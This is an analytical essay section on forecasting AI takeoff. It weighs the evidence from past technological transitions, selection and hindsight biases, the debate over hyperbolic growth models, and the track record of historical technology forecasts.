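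The J-curve and the weak-link account both allow for years of impressive AI with little measured growth, so we can't use current figures to choose between them. If productivity growth picked up while people still did many essential tasks, that would be evidence for the J-curve over the weak-link account.

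## How much can a few past transitions prove?

There isn't yet enough data on AI to choose between the main takeoff models, so much of the evidence has to come from earlier transitions. There are only a few of these, and AI may not resemble them. A simple calculation shows roughly how much they can prove.

### Three transitions at two to one

Suppose model A gave the actual outcome for steam a 40 percent chance, and model B gave it 20 percent. The steam case then favours A by 2 to 1. If the electricity and computer cases also each favour A by 2 to 1, and the three cases are independent, the ratios multiply to give 8 to 1. Someone who started with no preference should now give A an 89 percent chance of being the better model of these technologies.

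The cases may not be independent. Perhaps all three technologies raised growth slowly for the same reason, such as the time owners needed to reorganise their firms. Once we had learned this from steam, both models would make the same prediction for electricity and computers, so the later cases would add nothing and the evidence would stay at 2 to 1.

These ratios describe past transitions, and AI might work differently. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the mechanism behind the earlier transitions carries over to AI. The ratios apply in full if it does, and fall to 1 to 1 if it doesn't, because the evidence then favours neither model. Averaging 8 and 1 gives 4.5 to 1 for independent cases, and averaging 2 and 1 gives 1.5 to 1 for cases with a shared cause.

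Even these figures are on the high side. Averaging the ratios is correct only if the historical record would have been as unlikely as model B makes it whenever the mechanism doesn't carry over. A more natural assumption is that the past followed A or B whether or not the mechanism carries over, in which case the probabilities should be averaged instead. For independent cases, the average of 89 and 50 percent is 69 percent, or 2.3 to 1.

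| | Independent cases | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the past | 8 to 1 (89%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Evidence about AI, averaging the ratios | 4.5 to 1 (82%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |
| Evidence about AI, averaging the probabilities | 2.3 to 1 (69%) | 1.4 to 1 (58%) |

The choice of method matters more as cases accumulate. Ten independent transitions would favour A by 1,024:1. Averaging the ratios gives about 512:1 for AI, which is absurd if there is an even chance that the past is irrelevant. Averaging the probabilities gives just under 75 percent, or about 3:1, and adding more transitions could never raise it above 75 percent. It may therefore be more useful to study whether the mechanism applies to AI than to find another case. With three independent cases, raising the chance that the mechanism applies from 50 to 80 percent strengthens the evidence for A from 2.3:1 to 4.3:1.

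### Choosing the test with hindsight

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose each test before seeing the result. Suppose a sound model passes a test 80 percent of the time and a worthless one passes 10 percent of the time. One pass then favours the sound model by 8 to 1. But a tester who can pick from three episodes, four variables and two thresholds has 24 possible tests. If they are independent, a worthless model will pass at least one of them 92 percent of the time, and a sound model almost always will. If the tester reports only that the model passed a test, the report therefore favours the sound model by only about 1.1 to 1.

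The world output figures given earlier show how easily this can happen. Suppose a forecaster in 1913 started from the average growth rate since 1870 and assumed either constant growth or hyperbolic growth with Roodman's exponent of 0.55.

| Year | Constant growth (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Hyperbola | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 1973 | 9.7 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| 2019 | 25.3 | infinite since about 2000 | 73.6 |

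Constant growth is more accurate for 1950 and 2019. For 1973, the result depends on how the tester measures error. The hyperbola is closer as a ratio, at 1.4 times too high compared with 1.7 times too low for constant growth, but constant growth is slightly closer in dollars. A supporter of either model could choose a year and a measure that made that model look better. The exponent also comes from data up to 2019, which nobody had in 1913.

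Adjustable parameters give a modeller similar freedom within a single test. Christiano argues that adding parameters spreads a model's initial probability over more combinations of values. If three parameters each have ten plausible values, each combination starts with a thousandth of the model's probability, whereas each value in a one-parameter model starts with a tenth. If the two models start out equally likely, the best version of the three-parameter model has to fit the data 100 times better than the best version of the one-parameter model to become as probable.

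Hindsight easily gets into forecasts of past events, even when researchers have an AI system make them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers. Both filters often let through later information, which made a language model's forecasts look much more accurate than they were. The paper recommends searching a frozen archive instead, but an archive doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), firms made up of AI agents went through fifty years of technological change. Their scores rose as more hindsight got in, so the rise can't show whether they learned anything. The paper calls for tests on periods the model can't remember, with scores the model doesn't give itself.

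### Forgotten failures

Historians of technology mostly study inventions that succeeded. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The list included business computers and satellite television, but also human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Estimates of how long a major technology takes to raise growth leave out predicted technologies that never arrived, such as hibernation.

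Suppose twenty technologies looked equally promising in 1967 and three of them later transformed the economy. A study of those three might find an average wait of 25 years, but a forecaster in 1967 would also have needed to know that the other seventeen would never transform the economy. The choice of cases can also exaggerate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts, for example, began with trends in which somebody suspected a jump.

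AI has already earned large revenues, so forgotten failures are a poor comparison. A better one would cover every technology that reached a similar commercial size, including those that then stalled.

### When behaviour changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship can break down when people have a reason to change their behaviour. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers would come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the relationship would weaken. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any growth model that treats past habits as fixed.

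Saving is one such habit. Suppose machines can do all work, three dollars' worth of machines produce one dollar of output a year, and machines never wear out. If people invest 30 percent of their income, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. If they expect to be much richer soon and invest only 15 percent, it grows by 5 percent. If high returns lead them to invest 60 percent, it grows by 20 percent. A forecaster can't work out which of these will happen from the historical saving rate. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and derive their behaviour from those goals. GATE does this for investment, but the accuracy of its results then depends on how well its imaginary planner represents real investors.

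Forecasts can change behaviour too. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry built its plans around Moore's law, and quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chips may therefore have improved steadily partly because firms tried to keep up with the forecast. A technology without such a shared target might progress less regularly.

### Does one equation for ten thousand years deserve any weight?

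After Garfinkel's 2020 review, he, Roodman and Christiano debated how much anyone can learn from a one-variable model of economic history. Garfinkel thought it would be very surprising if a single equation with a few stable constants could describe such a varied process. Farming societies got their energy from plants and animals, had almost no organised research, and could send information no faster than a ship or a horse. He also noted that growth rates differ enormously between modern countries for reasons that have little to do with population. Growth can surge when a country removes an obstacle such as bad political institutions. Of the alternatives, he found it most likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling.

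Christiano replied that a long list of differences doesn't explain a sudden break unless they all changed together. If they changed at different times, growth would have sped up gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians do seem to think many of them changed within a few centuries, and that one can believe this without knowing why. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

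They also disagreed about whether growth was speeding up before industry. Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700 and estimated the exponent at roughly −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate. Christiano preferred to compare long periods. Output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but in Roodman's series it grew only 49-fold.

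This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on the doubtful figure for the year 1. Christiano acknowledged that if output had only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, constant growth at that rate would imply roughly a 100-fold rise over the previous ten thousand years, which is much more plausible. For output to have only doubled in Roodman's series, the true figure for the year 1 would have to be about 75 percent higher than his estimate, which is at the edge of the margin of error given earlier.

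Roodman defended simple models as a check on intuition. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people can forecast better, at least in the near term, when they also consider a view that ignores the details of the case. Roodman also argued that a growth model has to specify how its errors behave. If it doesn't, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline "fits" world population, because the error term absorbs every difference. His own model did specify this, so it could partly fail on nineteenth-century data. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but he hadn't seen a simple set of equations that produces them.

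Roodman thinks that giving the hyperbola even a little weight should raise the perceived odds of extreme outcomes, since it makes the expected value of future output infinite. But any formula that reaches infinity has this effect at any weight above zero, so an infinite expected value is no reason to trust one formula over another. Probabilities are more informative. For example, giving 5 percent weight to a model with an even chance of an explosion by 2047 adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability of an explosion by then.

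Christiano answers "maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether history points to explosive growth. He thinks this is enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades, and then looks at the technology itself. Garfinkel considers sudden breaks and a noisy hyperbola about equally plausible, and would give historians' accounts at least as much weight as the simplicity of an equation. Christiano's conclusion seems the safest, because it requires only that growth has sped up greatly before, whether suddenly or smoothly.

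### How old forecasts turned out

Forecasts published in advance are free of hindsight. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of a hundred innovations. They rated about 45 percent of the forecasts as accurate, and about 80 percent of those in computers and communications. Albright suggests that forecasts in these fields did better because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, so they appear to have been very overconfident.

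Timing is harder to predict. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A forecast counted as a success if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time horizon, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by six years and a five-year forecast by only a year and a half.

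Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much higher success rate in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, which scored 76 percent on average. Forecasts about information technology scored 87 percent, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65 percent. The test was easier than the one Fye and colleagues used, because a technology only had to exist somewhere in the world by the deadline. They also note that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

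The most worrying result for takeoff models may come from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976). Fewer than half of the American predictions it studied had come true or were coming true, and expertise helped little or not at all. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and a takeoff model has to predict both AI's abilities and their effects.

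Forecast accuracy also depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no initial advantage.

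These success rates don't transfer directly to takeoff models. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) mainly finds that we can learn surprisingly little from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 percent above the figure in Roodman's series. But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple rival forecast to show how difficult the question was. Muehlhauser is also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues used for comparison.

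### Two curves with opposite assumptions

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement about AI's future is about history rather than technology. It argues that people who confidently expect a transformation have to assume that history works in much the same way over very long periods and that technology will keep growing exponentially. An early example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

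Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. The forecaster Theodore Modis often fits S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, though he called this a rough idea rather than a scientific forecast. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. An S-curve has a ceiling built in and an exponential curve has none, so fitting either one can't show whether a ceiling exists.

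Fisher and Severini go further and say that the underlying questions can't be settled scientifically. This seems too strong, because a long historical curve becomes testable once its author commits to a date or a level. Adams and Modis both gave numbers that later events contradicted.

### What a convincing test would state in advance

A tester should fix at least five things before running a model. The table applies them to the comparison from 1913.

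| To state in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Cutoff date | 1913, with the forecast ending in 1973 |
| Data | One named series of world output, without any figures after 1913 |
| Parameters | An exponent estimated only from those data, by a stated method |
| Rival model | Constant growth with random shocks, fitted to the same data |
| Failure | The hyperbola gives actual output in 1973 a lower probability than the rival does |

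The tester should also check that the two models make different predictions. With a cutoff in 1700, the simple hyperbola and constant growth gave almost the same forecast for 1820, so the outcome could hardly favour either one.

A tester who writes down the rules still knows what happened after 1913. The tester can reduce this problem by applying the same rules to every available cutoff date and reporting all the results. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought agree on bets in advance and keep a public score. Before anyone tests the takeoff models, supporters of each side could agree on the episodes, the measure of error and the result that would count as a loss.
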